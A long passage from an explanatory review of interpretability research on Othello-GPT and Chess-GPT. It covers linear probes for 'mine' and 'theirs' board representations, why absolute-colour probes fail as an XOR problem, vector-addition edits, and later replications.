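Later attempts needed more care. The scale of the edit mattered a fair amount, and he suspected that setting the coordinate to a fixed size would work better than multiplying its existing value. The first time an edit after layer 4 didn't really work, he got a good result by editing after layer 3. He took this as a sign that the network doesn't finish computing the whole board at one layer and start using it at the next. Flipping two discs at once to make a third square illegal had the right effect, but it was weaker and more fragile.

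Even the successful edits were incomplete, because the newly legal moves usually got lower scores than the moves that had been legal all along. In the unedited games Nanda looked at, legal moves typically had log probabilities of about −2 (1 in 7) and illegal moves about −11 (1 in 60,000). He argued that an edit that raises a move from −11 to −4 (about 1 in 55) has still had a major impact. Such a move would be over a thousand times as likely as before, but only about a seventh as likely as an ordinary legal move.

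He offered several plausible explanations for the shortfall but didn't test any of them. He had trained the probes two layers later than the point where he made the edits, and on each player's moves separately. The network might already have used a partly finished board before the edit reached it. Dropout could also have left copies of the information along other directions, which the edit didn't change.

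### The limits he stated

Nanda called the interventions the weakest part of his investigation. He reported case studies, which he said were the first few things he tried, not selected as the best. He had no time left for a systematic test and hadn't thought of a principled way to run one at scale. Later in the same write-up, he suggested using the ICLR paper's natural and unnatural test sets, which he and his colleagues went on to do. The post therefore shows that linear edits sometimes work, but not how often they work or whether they match the nonlinear method's error of 0.12 on the natural set.

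He also pointed out that his probes had an easier task than the original ones, because his left out the early and late moves and he believed the originals had covered whole games. He hadn't checked whether leaving those moves out was necessary. His result called for a single probe trained on "mine" and "theirs", but he hadn't trained one yet, and he listed this among the things to clean up before anyone turned the work into a paper.

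The network Nanda had inherited was trained with dropout, a weakness of the network rather than of his method. Dropout makes a network store information redundantly, which complicates any experiment that removes or edits one component. Nanda suggested that anyone continuing the work train a new Othello-GPT without it. At the top of the post, he wrote that he was confident in the main results but that some of the finer details were probably wrong.

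A reader in March 2023 had good reason to accept the post's claim that linear probes can read the board, and to regard as likely its claim that the network uses the same directions. The first claim rests on thousands of positions, and the transfer between players would be hard to explain if the labels were wrong. The second rests on a handful of edits that Nanda adjusted by hand.

He was more cautious about other networks, calling the result moderate evidence that networks in general represent features linearly. Othello is far simpler than language and has an exact correct answer for every square. He also thought Othello-GPT was probably larger than its task required, whereas language models are always too small for theirs. Two directions for each of 64 squares would take up 128 of the 512 dimensions in the residual stream. Othello-GPT can spare them because it only has to predict legal moves,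 but a language model might learn shortcuts that use less capacity.

### Replies in the comments

The most direct challenge in the comments was to Nanda's claim that his result was further evidence that people can understand neural networks deeply. One commenter agreed that it was evidence but worried that researchers may keep finding the circuits that are easy to understand and never notice the ones they can't, with no way to tell how much they are missing. Nanda accepted that this selection effect was a valid concern and that his work was not notable evidence against it. He replied that nobody knows where understanding will run out, if it does, and that each success should make people expect the limit to be further away. His reply is reasonable, but it doesn't solve the selection problem, because the easiest circuits would produce early successes wherever the limit lay.

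A longer exchange began with the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games, which had a worse board representation. One reader proposed training a network on legal moves first, freezing its layers, and adding new ones that learn to play well. Nanda thought this might work, but that the finished network might not use the board representation in the frozen layers.

A commenter posting as gwern went further and argued that a perfect player would have no reason to represent the full board, because an agent trained to maximise reward needs to represent only what affects its reward. In gwern's example, if Othello had a button that won the game on the first move, such an agent would learn to press the button and learn nothing about Othello. Another commenter doubted that real training ever gets close to this limit. Gwern conceded that many systems would stop short of it, but expected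 small specialised ones to discard much of what they don't need.

The argument has limited bearing on Othello-GPT, because neither version learned by maximising reward. The championship version's top choice was also illegal 5% of the time, so it is unlikely to have played so well that it could discard the board.

Others asked why anyone was surprised. One commenter pointed out that even early word vectors reflected real geography, and argued that a next-word predictor with complicated enough statistics is a world model, with no sharp line between the two. Nanda disagreed, replying that a world model is an algorithm with interacting parts, and that it works in new situations where a table of memorised sequences would fail. The commenter still saw a continuum and asked when a simple statistical model would become a world model as parameters were added, a question they didn't settle.

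None of these replies disputed the linear probes. The readers who challenged Nanda most accepted the "mine" and "theirs" finding and argued about what it implied for larger networks and other kinds of training.

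## Why the choice of labels decides whether a linear probe works

Nanda called the board in Othello-GPT "a pathological example for linear probes" because "mine" and "theirs" swap colours with every move. A disc that stays black is "mine" on Black's turn and "theirs" on White's.

### One disc, four cases

For a tile that holds a disc, let s be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The disc's absolute colour c, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then s × m.

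| To move | s | Owner of the disc | m | Colour | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +1 | player to move | +1 | black | +1 |
| Black | +1 | opponent | −1 | white | −1 |
| White | −1 | player to move | +1 | white | −1 |
| White | −1 | opponent | −1 | black | +1 |

Suppose the residual stream holds s along one direction and m along another. A linear probe can compute a·s + b·m + d for any fixed numbers a, b and d, and output "black" when the result is positive. To get both black rows right, it needs a + b + d > 0 and −a − b + d > 0. Adding the two gives d > 0. To get both white rows right, it needs a − b + d < 0 and −a + b + d < 0, which add up to d < 0. No choice of d satisfies both, so no linear probe gets all four rows right. A linear probe can get relative colour right in every row because it only has to read m.

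This is the XOR problem, named after the logical operation "exclusive or". A disc is white when exactly one of the statements "Black is to move" and "the player to move owns this disc" is true. *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem* (2026) credits Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert with observing that no linear classifier can solve it.

### Why the probe ends up guessing

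The proof only rules out a perfect score. A linear rule can get three of the four rows right, for example by predicting "black" only when s + m − 1 is positive. If the four cases are equally common, this rule gets 75% of the disc colours right. Discs cover about 53% of the tiles, so a probe using it would get only about 13% of all tiles wrong. Li and colleagues' linear probes had error rates of at least 20.4%, so they can't have learned this rule.

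The trained probes missed the rule s + m − 1 because training minimises cross-entropy loss, where one confident mistake can outweigh several correct answers. Used directly as the score for black over white, the rule has an average loss of about 1.00 over the four rows, which is higher than the 0.69 for a probe that always gives black and white equal probability.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that training a linear probe with this loss is a convex problem. Any point where the slope is zero therefore has the lowest possible loss. At a = b = d = 0, the slope depends only on the averages of c × s, c × m and c. Since c = sm and both s² and m² equal 1, these are the averages of m, s and sm. All three are zero if each side is to move equally often, each owns half the discs, and ownership doesn't depend on whose turn it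 is. The best linear probe then ignores both features and does no better than guessing.

The average of c × m equals the average of s, so absolute colour is uncorrelated with relative colour whenever the turns are balanced and independent of ownership. In an Othello game without passes, White is to move in 30 of the positions after moves 1 to 59 and Black in 29, so the turns are almost exactly balanced. Even if the network has a feature that, together with the turn, completely determines the colour, a linear probe trained on black and white will give that feature a weight of almost zero.

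### Two ReLU units are enough

A nonlinear probe can recover the colour from the same two features:

c = ReLU(s + m) + ReLU(−s − m) − 1

One of the two units is positive when s and m have the same sign, and both are zero when the signs differ. Their sum is therefore 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one, and subtracting 1 gives c. Li and colleagues' probe formula has no constant term, but two more units can replace the constant, because c also equals (|s + m| − |s − m|)/2.

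Nanda guessed that the original nonlinear probe worked this way, in which case it would have needed between two and four hidden units per tile. Li and colleagues found that their nonlinear probes became more accurate with more hidden units, but this is weak support for the guess, because a wider probe should also do better if the model represents the board nonlinearly.

The nonlinear probe does only the easy part of working out a disc's colour, which is accounting for whose turn it is. The turn depends only on whether the number of moves so far is odd or even, whereas finding a disc's owner requires tracking every flip. An untrained network hasn't computed ownership, so the probe did little better on one than guessing the colours.

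### Checking the explanation against the error rates

If this explanation is right, a linear probe for black, white and empty should recognise the empty tiles but tell black from white little better than chance. Its expected error depends on how many tiles are empty. The ICLR paper gives two error rates for always answering "empty", 52.95% and 47%, so the expected error depends on which is right.

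Counting discs confirms the higher figure. The board starts with four discs and gains one with each move, so it has 4 + t discs after t moves. Over moves 1 to 59, the average is 34 discs on 64 tiles, so always answering "empty" is wrong on 53.1% of tiles. Games that end before the board is full may account for the small difference between 53.1% and 52.95%.

The predicted error is therefore 26.5%, the rate for a probe that reads occupancy perfectly and guesses every colour. Three sets of measurements can test this prediction. Li and colleagues made the first, and Nanda and colleagues later made the second by training probes on the same network. The third comes from *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, for which Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained an eight-layer network on random games. The figures in the last column below are calculated from the published error rates and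 do not appear in the papers. They assume that the probe makes no mistakes about occupancy.

| Linear probe for black, white and empty | Tiles wrong | Implied share of colours right |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from guessing | 26.5% | 50% |
| Li and colleagues, untrained network | 26.7–28.9% | 45–50% |
| Li and colleagues, trained network | 20.4–23.1% | 56–61% |
| Nanda and colleagues, same trained network, layers 2 to 8 | 25.0–25.6% | 52–53% |
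| Hazineh and colleagues, their own network | 24.2–25.1% | 53–54% |

The untrained network does slightly worse than predicted, probably because random weights obscure which tiles are full. The two later measurements on trained networks are slightly better than predicted, and the rules of Othello can account for most of the difference.

The prediction assumed that each side owns half the discs, which isn't quite true. The player who has just moved has added a disc and flipped at least one, so they tend to have more discs. In the game f5, f6, e6, f4, e3, c5, the disc counts after each of the six moves add up to 45, and the player who had just moved owned 29 of those. A disc is therefore more likely to be white when Black is to move, and a linear probe can exploit this using only whose turn it is.

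The size of this effect can be estimated from the average number of discs a move flips. If that number is k, a move changes the difference between the two sides' disc counts by 2k + 1 on average. As long as neither colour has a lasting advantage, the player who has just moved leads by half of that on average, or k + ½ discs. With k = 2, a probe that assigns every disc to that player gets about 24.5% of all tiles wrong. With k = 1, the lowest value the rules allow, it gets 25.3% wrong. The error rates in the two later papers are therefore about what one would expect from a probe that decodes which tiles are occupied and whose turn it is, but not who owns each disc.

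### What the arithmetic leaves unexplained

The explanation fits Li and colleagues' own trained network less well. Their linear probe had an error rate 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points lower than Nanda and colleagues' probe at the same layers of the same network, with the same labels. This may be because Li and colleagues split individual positions at random, so positions from one game could land in both the training and the validation set, while Nanda and colleagues tested on separate games. But the same split should also have helped the probe on the untrained network, and that probe did no better than guessing.

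The network may weakly represent absolute colour. The XOR argument depends on the residual stream containing s and m but no direction for their product. If the network also stored the product, a linear probe could read black and white directly.

This can happen even where the product has no obvious use. In a 2024 forum post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks reported that linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could read XORs of unrelated features. One commenter suggested that a network computes one feature slightly differently when another is present, which would leave a small but systematic trace of the combination. Another tried a similar experiment on a different model and got over 90% accuracy on the separate features but at most 75% on their XOR, no better than the three-out-of-four rule.

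*Compressed Computation* (2025) gives a reason why two probes might pick up different amounts of such a trace. In its small artificial network, a linear readout could recover an XOR, but only with much larger weights than it needed for a single feature. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights will therefore tend to leave the XOR out. Nanda and colleagues used such a penalty, which might have hidden a weak signal in Othello-GPT. This is only a guess, and it would explain a few percentage points at most.

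Two of Nanda and colleagues' figures also look wrong. They report 34–37% accuracy for linear probes on an untrained network, although always answering "empty" would get 47%. They also report 62.2% for absolute colour at the first layer of the trained network, hardly better than the 61.8% they got by choosing the most likely state for each tile and move number without looking at the game. Hazineh and colleagues measured 75.7% at the same layer of their own network. Faulty training or scoring of Nanda and colleagues' probes seems the most likely cause. Neither figure affects the comparison at the later layers.

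### Why the gradient edits worked either way

The same algebra shows why Li and colleagues' interventions couldn't reveal how the network stores the board. Let d_s and d_m be perpendicular directions of length 1 for the turn and for the ownership of one disc, so that s and m are the coordinates of x along them. If the nonlinear probe computes c as the product of these coordinates, its gradient is

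∂c/∂x = s d_m + m d_s

At a fixed turn, only m can vary, and the gradient of c with respect to m is s. The edit therefore moves x along the relative-colour direction, and s determines whether it moves in the positive or negative direction.

For example, after Black's f5 and White's f6, Black is to move and e5 is white, so s = +1 and m = −1. Making e5 black requires raising c, which moves x towards "mine". Black then plays e6, which turns e5 black and passes the turn to White, so s = −1 and m is still −1. Making e5 white again requires lowering c, which also moves x towards "mine" because s is now negative. A fixed vector for "black" would push the wrong way on every other move. Li and colleagues unknowingly avoided this problem by computing a new gradient for each position.

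The second component, m d_s, changes the turn, which also switches the probe's answer for e5 but reverses its reading of every other disc. As the edit proceeds in small steps, both coordinates change while s² − m² stays constant, so the smaller one reaches zero first and changes sign. The edit therefore changes the disc's owner, as intended, when the turn has the larger coordinate, but when ownership does, it changes the turn instead, and the probe gives the desired colour although the disc still has the same owner. The version with four ReLU units behaves similarly because its gradient lies entirely along the smaller coordinate.

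The low error rates after the edits suggest that the edits changed the ownership in nearly all cases. Any push along the turn direction probably did little damage, because the legal moves depend only on which discs are "mine", which are "theirs" and which tiles are empty, not on whether the player to move is Black or White.

If the network instead stored black and white in some curved form, and its later layers decoded it, the gradient of an accurate probe would again point in whatever direction changes the colour at that position, and the predicted moves would again change to match. The unnatural boards don't distinguish the two cases, because at a given turn every arrangement of black and white discs is also an arrangement of "mine" and "theirs".

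### Controls that could have separated the explanations

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind such methods, treats the type of probe and the property it looks for as two separate choices. Li and colleagues varied only the type of probe. The most direct check would have been to train the same linear probe, with the same black and white labels, only on positions where Black is to move. With s fixed, c equals m, so the probe should become almost perfect if the network stores relative colour linearly. If the network's representation of the board were essentially nonlinear, there would be no particular reason for the probe to improve. Nanda ran this test with separate probes for each player. It only requires splitting the data by turn, not having thought of "mine" and "theirs" beforehand.

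A linear probe's success on each player's moves wouldn't show whether the network uses the same direction on both turns. If the network stored ownership along one direction u on Black's turns and an unrelated direction v on White's, a linear probe could read absolute colour on all moves by using u − v. The ICLR paper's probe couldn't do this. Its failure, which Li and colleagues took as evidence against a linear board, is therefore some evidence for a linear board in which the network uses much the same direction on both turns.

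"Emergent World Representations" could also have scored colour separately from occupancy. A linear probe's poor score on colour alone suggests that the labels may be cancelling out a signal, which is easy to miss when the probe gets nearly 80% of tiles right overall.

A third check would have compared gradients that the intervention experiments already produced, with no need for new labels or probes. If the representation is linear, the part of a tile's gradient that changes ownership should lie along the same line in every board position, and its sign should depend only on whose turn it is. If the representation is curved, the direction would generally depend on the rest of the board as well. The check would also have needed a direction for s, to separate out the part of the gradient that changes the turn. Nanda suggested estimating this direction from the vectors that encode each move's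 place in the list, and later researchers took up the idea.

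## The BlackboxNLP paper and the first replication

In September 2023, six months after the post, Nanda released a full paper on the linear board with Andrew Lee of the University of Michigan and Martin Wattenberg of Harvard. They published it that December in the proceedings of BlackboxNLP, a workshop in Singapore on analysing neural networks. Wattenberg had also co-written the ICLR paper whose claim the new paper helped correct and, by Nanda's account, had expected the representation to be nonlinear.

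According to the paper's contribution statement, Nanda discovered the relative-colour representation, showed that simple vector arithmetic was enough to edit it, led an initial version of the experiments and write-up, and advised throughout. Lee ran all the experiments in the paper, led the writing, and made the new findings about empty tiles, flipped discs and late-game positions. Wattenberg helped with editing and contributed an analogy about distance. Because Lee ran the experiments himself, the paper is also a partial check on the post, though both used the network that Li and colleagues had trained.

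### One probe for both players

The post had used separate probes for Black's moves and White's moves. Lee trained one linear probe per layer for both, with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". He had 3.5 million games to train on, but the probes stopped improving after about 100,000 training samples. He then tested them on 1,000 games that he had held back. Nanda and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent of tiles:

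| Layer | Linear, absolute colour | Nonlinear, absolute colour | Linear, relative colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.2 | not given | 90.9 |
| 2 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 6 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 7 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 8 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

At layer 7, the linear probe for relative colour misclassifies about one tile in every four boards, while the nonlinear probe for absolute colour misclassifies almost one per board. The nonlinear probe is more powerful, so its higher error rate is probably due to its labels.

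A single probe is also a stricter test than the post's pair because it must use the same direction on both players' turns. Its 99.6% accuracy confirms what Nanda inferred from the transfer between his two probes.

The paper doesn't include a nonlinear probe for relative colour. Such a probe might have shown whether the network also holds some board information in a nonlinear form, but the linear probe's error was only 0.4%, so a nonlinear probe could have improved on it very little.

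The paper labels black discs "mine" at odd positions in the move list and white discs "mine" at even ones, which is correct only if nobody passes. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, points out that players are sometimes forced to pass, particularly near the end of a game, and he labelled each board from the perspective of the player whose turn it actually was. If a pass takes up no place in the list, the odd-even rule gives every disc the wrong label after a single pass. The probe's 99.6% accuracy means this can't affect many positions, but it may lower the measured accuracy late in the game.

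### Editing by adding a vector

The paper put linear edits through the systematic test that the post had lacked: 1,000 cases with the ICLR paper's scoring. In slightly simplified notation, the edit is

x′ = x + αw

Here w is the probe's weight vector for the chosen tile and the desired state, and α sets the strength of the edit. To make the model represent an opponent's disc on e5 as the player's own, the experimenter adds the "mine" vector for e5, whichever colour is to move. Unlike the earlier edits, this one adds the same vector in every position.

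Lee also tested a new kind of edit, which erases a disc by adding the "empty" vector for its tile. Suppose Black has played f5 and White has answered f6, so that Black may now play c4, d3, e6 or f7. If the disc on f5 disappears, f7 becomes illegal because no black disc remains on the far side of f6. But f5 becomes legal, since a black disc there would outflank e5. The network should therefore predict f5, even though f5 is already in the move list and no game in the training data repeats a move.

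The table gives the average number of errors per case.

| Edit | Null intervention | Gradient edit, nonlinear probe | Vector addition, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

For flipping, the two methods perform equally well. Any case with a mistake scores at least 2, so an average of 0.10 means mistakes in at most 50 of the 1,000 cases, and 0.12 means at most 60. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. For erasing, the same calculation gives at most 10 cases for vector addition and 55 for the gradient edit, a gap that is much harder to attribute to chance.

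The erasing result calls for some caution because, as Nanda had found, a probe's "empty" direction can partly match the directions that the network uses to score moves. Pushing a tile towards "empty" may therefore raise the score for playing there directly, without the later layers using the board state. But this shortcut would not explain why other moves change, as f7 does in the example, and it would cause errors whenever the erased tile is not a legal move. An error of 0.02 is still good evidence that the later layers use the "empty" direction as part of a board representation.

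The post had shown only that linear edits sometimes work. On the benchmark, they work as reliably as the gradient method, which had provided the best evidence that the model represents the board internally.

### How many layers to edit

The experimenter adds the vector at every layer. An appendix to the paper reports that Othello-GPT changes its predictions only if the experimenter edits enough layers. Nanda and colleagues offer two related hypotheses. Later layers may still use information from earlier layers that the edit left in the residual stream. The network may also repair itself after an edit, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Hydra Effect*. They found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated, even in models trained without dropout. Nanda had suspected that dropout made Othello-GPT redundant, but this finding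 suggests that dropout may not be the only reason.

The number of layers needed probably also depends on the size of the added vectors. Baldwin trained his own eight-layer network and, after tuning the vectors' size, got nearly perfect predictions in individual examples by adding them after layer 4 alone.

### How attention marks a played tile

Because the probes are linear, Lee could compare their directions with the network's own weights. He began with empty tiles, which the network can track just by passing each move on to the later positions in the list.

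Attention heads can do this in one step. When a head attends to an earlier move m, it takes the vector for m, multiplies it by two of its weight matrices, V and O, and adds the result to the current residual stream. In the first layer this result depends mainly on the token itself, so Lee could calculate it from the weights without running a game:

played(m) = Emb[m] · V · O

If the heads mark tiles as played, this vector should point away from the probe's direction for "m is empty". He checked this by computing their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average over the 60 playable tiles was −0.862, so the probe's "empty" direction is largely the reverse of "someone has played here". This is very unlikely to be chance, because two random directions in 512 dimensions usually have a similarity within about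 0.1 of zero.

A second measurement is consistent with this. The probe distinguishes empty tiles from full ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first layer's attention heads, and with 98.9% accuracy immediately after them, before the first MLP. This supports Nanda's view in the post that a single attention layer can compute which tiles are empty.

Lee also ran 4,569 partial games that contained a particular move, and compared them with legal versions in which another move replaced it. He measured how much each first-layer head changed the probability that the tile was empty. Two of the eight heads responded only when the player to move had played there, and three only when the opponent had. The network thus separates the two players' moves from its first layer on, whichever of them is Black. This evidence for relative colour doesn't depend on the choice of labels for a board probe, because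 the alternating pattern is visible in the attention heads themselves.

### Discs that have just flipped

Ownership is harder to compute than occupancy, and the paper offers only a clue about how the network computes it. Lee trained another set of linear probes to detect which discs the latest move had flipped. Few discs flip on any one move, so a probe could reach high accuracy by always predicting "not flipped". He therefore reported the F1 score, which is high only if the probe finds most of the flipped discs and raises few false alarms. The F1 score rises from 74.8 out of 100 at layer 1 to 97.1 at layer 6.

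This feature was unexpected because it would be most useful for updating a board move by move, which a transformer can't do. It might still be a step in some other method of computing the board. Later researchers investigated this by looking for rule-like explanations of what individual neurons do.

To test whether the network uses the feature, Lee picked a disc that the latest move had flipped and subtracted its "flipped" direction. The network should then predict moves as if the disc had not been flipped. The average error fell from 1.686 without the edit to 0.486 with it. So the edit has an effect, but it leaves about 29% of the baseline error, compared with about 4% after an ordinary colour edit.

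Even this result has more than one possible explanation. A disc that has just flipped always belongs to the player who moved last, so it is always "yours" from the next player's perspective. A probe for flipped discs can therefore do better by giving weight to the "yours" direction, and subtracting its vector would then push the disc directly back towards "mine". That would change some predictions even if the network made no separate use of the "flipped" feature. Comparing the two directions, or removing their shared part before the edit, would have distinguished these explanations.

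### Moves before boards

If the network computed the board first and derived the legal moves from it, the board should always become readable at an earlier layer than the moves. To test this, Lee looked for the first layer at which the probe read all 64 tiles correctly and the first layer at which the N most probable moves were exactly the N legal ones. He got the move probabilities at each layer by applying the network's final scoring matrix to the residual stream after that layer, skipping the remaining layers.

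The expected order held early in the game, but from about move 30 the correct moves sometimes appeared before the correct board, and this became more common towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has simpler ways of finding moves when the board is nearly full. Each of the few empty tiles left by then is more likely to be a legal move, so the network might need to compute only whether a tile is empty and whether, say, certain discs surround it.

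Requiring a perfect board makes the test strict. Even a probe with 99.6% accuracy per tile and independent errors would read all 64 tiles correctly only about 77% of the time. But the pattern also held in two looser versions of the test, one that required only 90% of the tiles to be correct and one that counted only the tiles that made each legal move possible. The second is more convincing because it leaves out discs that don't affect the next move.

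The network still uses the board at that stage, however. Lee repeated the editing test on 1,000 positions after move 30 and got an average error of 0.112, compared with 1.988 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues consider two ways to reconcile this with the early appearance of legal moves. The network may contain several circuits, meaning separate computations that lead to the same prediction. Or it may make a rough prediction in the early layers and use the board to refine it in later ones.

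Some evidence supports gradual refinement. When Lee applied the final scoring matrix after layer 1, the top-ranked move was legal 78.5% of the time, and this figure rose with every layer to 99.9% after layer 8. This doesn't rule out separate circuits, since several could add to the same scores at different depths.

The probes' accuracy also falls towards the end of the game. The paper leaves open whether the network computes the full board poorly because it has simpler methods available, or learned those methods because the full board is too hard to compute. If forced passes gave some late positions the wrong labels, part of the fall would come from the labels rather than the network.

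### What counts as linear

Nanda and colleagues write that their results "do not contradict" those of Li and colleagues. They are right about the measurements, since a linear probe for black and white still fails, at about 75% accuracy, and a nonlinear one still succeeds. The new edits also support the ICLR paper's main claim, that the network represents the board and uses that representation.

The claim that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way" is harder to accept, because the nonlinearity turned out to depend on the labels. Elsewhere in the paper, Nanda and colleagues describe the board as "actually *linearly* encoded" and the choice of black and white as an example of researchers projecting their preconceptions onto a network. In a footnote they add that, in hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are perfectly sensible categories for a game whose rules are the same for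 both sides.

Wattenberg's analogy makes the general point. By Newton's law, the gravitational force between two masses at a distance r is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Suppose a network has a perfect model of the physical world, and a researcher finds a neuron in it whose value is r², the square of a distance. The representation is nonlinear if the feature is distance, but linear if the feature is squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's formula for gravity. The paper concludes that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

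Taken to its limit, this argument would make the linear representation hypothesis impossible to refute, because a researcher could describe whatever a direction encodes and call that the feature. The Othello result avoids this problem for two reasons. The rules of Othello define "my disc" and "your disc" independently of the network, and the edits show that the later layers use these directions as information about ownership. A failed edit would have counted against the claim, even if the probe had predicted the board state accurately.

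The analogy also understates how much the choice of feature mattered in Othello. If the distance r is spread evenly between zero and some maximum, its correlation with its square is about 0.97, so a linear probe for distance would do fairly well on Wattenberg's neuron, and the researcher would notice a signal. Absolute and relative colour are almost uncorrelated, so in Othello, linear probes trained on the wrong labels missed nearly all of the signal.

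### Networks of other depths

In October 2023, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, all at Harvard, released a similar study, which they presented at a NeurIPS workshop that year. They trained their own networks and wrote their own edits, but they didn't discover relative colour independently. In their longer project report, *Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks*, they say that Nanda's post came first and "directly influenced" their work. In the workshop paper, they say only that the post pointed to a linear encoding without an interpretable representation, although it had proposed "my colour" and "their colour".

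The study is a valuable replication because it used a different network. Hazineh and colleagues trained an eight-layer model on the synthetic games and fitted one linear probe per layer, using relative labels. Accuracy rose from 90.8% at layer 1 to 99.5% at layers 6 to 8. At every layer, it was within 0.1 percentage points of the accuracy Lee measured on the original network. The linear board representation is therefore not peculiar to one set of weights, though both networks had the same design and learned from the same kind of games.

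The results for the attention heads also agree. In the first layer of their network, three of the eight heads attended to the moves of the player about to move and two to the opponent's. Lee found the same number of specialised heads, five. In layers 3 and 4, almost all heads were one of these two types. In the last two layers, many heads instead attended to the first move of the game or the most recent moves.

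They also trained smaller networks, with one to eight layers and either one or eight attention heads per layer. The smallest, with one layer and one head, predicted a legal move about 95% of the time, while the best reached 99.9%. A network's depth made little difference to probe accuracy at a given layer. Probes on the first layer of a one-layer network were about as accurate as probes on the first layer of an eight-layer one.

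### Editing one layer at a time

Hazineh and colleagues edited a single layer, which let them ask where in the network the board matters. They chose a target board s′ and used gradient descent to find an activation vector z′ from which the linear probe would read it:

z′ = argmin_z Loss(Linear(z), s′)

This resembles the ICLR paper's procedure, but the probe is linear, so each gradient step is a weighted sum of the probe's directions. If the search starts from the original activation, the result is the same kind of edit as adding vectors by hand, except that the procedure sets how much of each vector to add and can change many tiles at once.

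Their main test used two possible moves from the same position. After Black's f5, for example, White can play f4 or f6. The resulting boards differ in four tiles: f4, f6, e4 and e5, since each move also flips a different disc. The experimenter gives the network the game with f6, replaces one layer's activation with a vector that encodes the board after f4, and compares the predicted scores with those the network gives for the game with f4. They measured the match by cosine similarity and averaged it over 50 games.

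The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had almost no effect in the last two layers, even though probe accuracy was close to its highest there, which surprised Hazineh and colleagues. Li and colleagues had found the same limit with their own edits. The board state can still be decoded after the network has stopped using it, so high probe accuracy at a layer does not reliably indicate that an edit will work there.

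Successful edits at one layer don't necessarily contradict the BlackboxNLP paper, which found that several layers needed editing. The editing methods may explain part of the difference, because the gradient procedure keeps adjusting the edit until the probe's output matches the whole target board. The scores also aren't comparable, because cosine similarity gives credit for predictions that move part of the way, while Lee's error count requires the correct moves to rank highest.

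The two papers disagree more clearly about late positions. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that their network may rely only on "surface statistics" near the end of a game, when few continuations are left. Lee's late-game edits are evidence against this for the original network, since they changed its predictions almost as accurately as edits in general did. In the longer report, Chiu and colleagues suspect instead that the length of the game affects the similarity measure itself, because the number of legal moves changes how the scores are distributed.

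Hazineh and colleagues also claim more about the one-layer network than their evidence supports. Their edits to that network failed, and they conclude that it doesn't use its board to choose moves. But they could edit it only after its single layer, leaving only the matrix that scores the moves. That matrix takes weighted sums, and a weighted sum of separate tiles can't express the rule that a move needs an enemy disc next to it and a friendly disc beyond. The edit would fail there even if the layer had used a board earlier. In the longer report they acknowledge that the position of the probe is the likely reason for the failure, but they still suggest that such networks may succeed by memorising. A better test would have been to edit between the attention heads and the MLP, where Lee had found that occupancy was already readable in the larger network.

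## Chess-playing models: a second result published first as a blog post

By the end of 2023, researchers had found a linear representation of the board only in networks trained on random Othello games. In Li and colleagues' network trained on championship games, the representation was much poorer, and it was unclear whether the cause was human play or a shortage of data. Adam Karvonen, an independent researcher, considered the reliance on random games a major caveat because nobody can produce useful computer code, for instance, by sampling programs at random.

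In January 2024, Karvonen (2024) reported in the blog post *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* that linear probes could read the pieces almost perfectly from networks he had trained on chess. The probes classified pieces as "mine" or "theirs", the division that had worked in Othello. A second post in March, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, added interventions. The refereed paper, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, appeared at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) the same year.

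### Learning chess one character at a time

The paper describes two networks, one with eight layers and 25 million parameters, the other with 16 layers and 50 million. Both have a residual stream of 512 numbers, like Othello-GPT, but Karvonen trained them without dropout. Karvonen used 16 million human games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the main collection of human games used to train the championship network. The larger network took 38 hours to train on four graphics cards.

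The networks learn to predict the next character of games written in standard PGN notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without being given the board or the rules. "Nf3" records that a knight moved to f3 but not where it came from, so a reader has to know which knight could get there. The notation Toshniwal and colleagues used for their chess models included the starting square.

The 16-layer network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and the eight-layer network 99.6%. Against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish, they scored 64% and 46% respectively, with a draw counting as half a win. Karvonen estimates that this level has an Elo rating of about 1300, compared with an average of 1690 for a typical Lichess game in his data. To check whether the networks were replaying memorised games, he took a random sample of 100 games and found that every one had departed from the training data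 by the tenth turn.

A chess board is harder to read in one respect, because each square can hold any of six kinds of piece from either side. But a chess move normally changes only two squares, while an Othello move can flip discs all along a line. Chess pieces also never change colour, so "white" and "black" seem even more natural as labels than they did in Othello. With relative labels, a white knight is "mine" on one turn and "theirs" on the next.

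Switching labels every turn need not require extra computation, since each position in the text has its own residual stream. Karvonen guessed that the network learns one procedure for choosing a move and reuses it for both players. This makes sense for knights and rooks, which move the same way for either side, but less so for pawns, which advance in opposite directions.

### Reading the pieces

Karvonen trained a linear probe for each square at each layer, which classifies the square into one of 13 classes: empty, or one of six kinds of piece belonging to either side. He trained the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000, none of which the networks had seen.

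A game in PGN has no clear board state halfway through a move, for example after the "N" of "Nf3". He therefore read the activations at the full stop before White's move and at the space before Black's. He also used the shortcut from Nanda's Othello post, training separate probes for each player's turns instead of relabelling the pieces.

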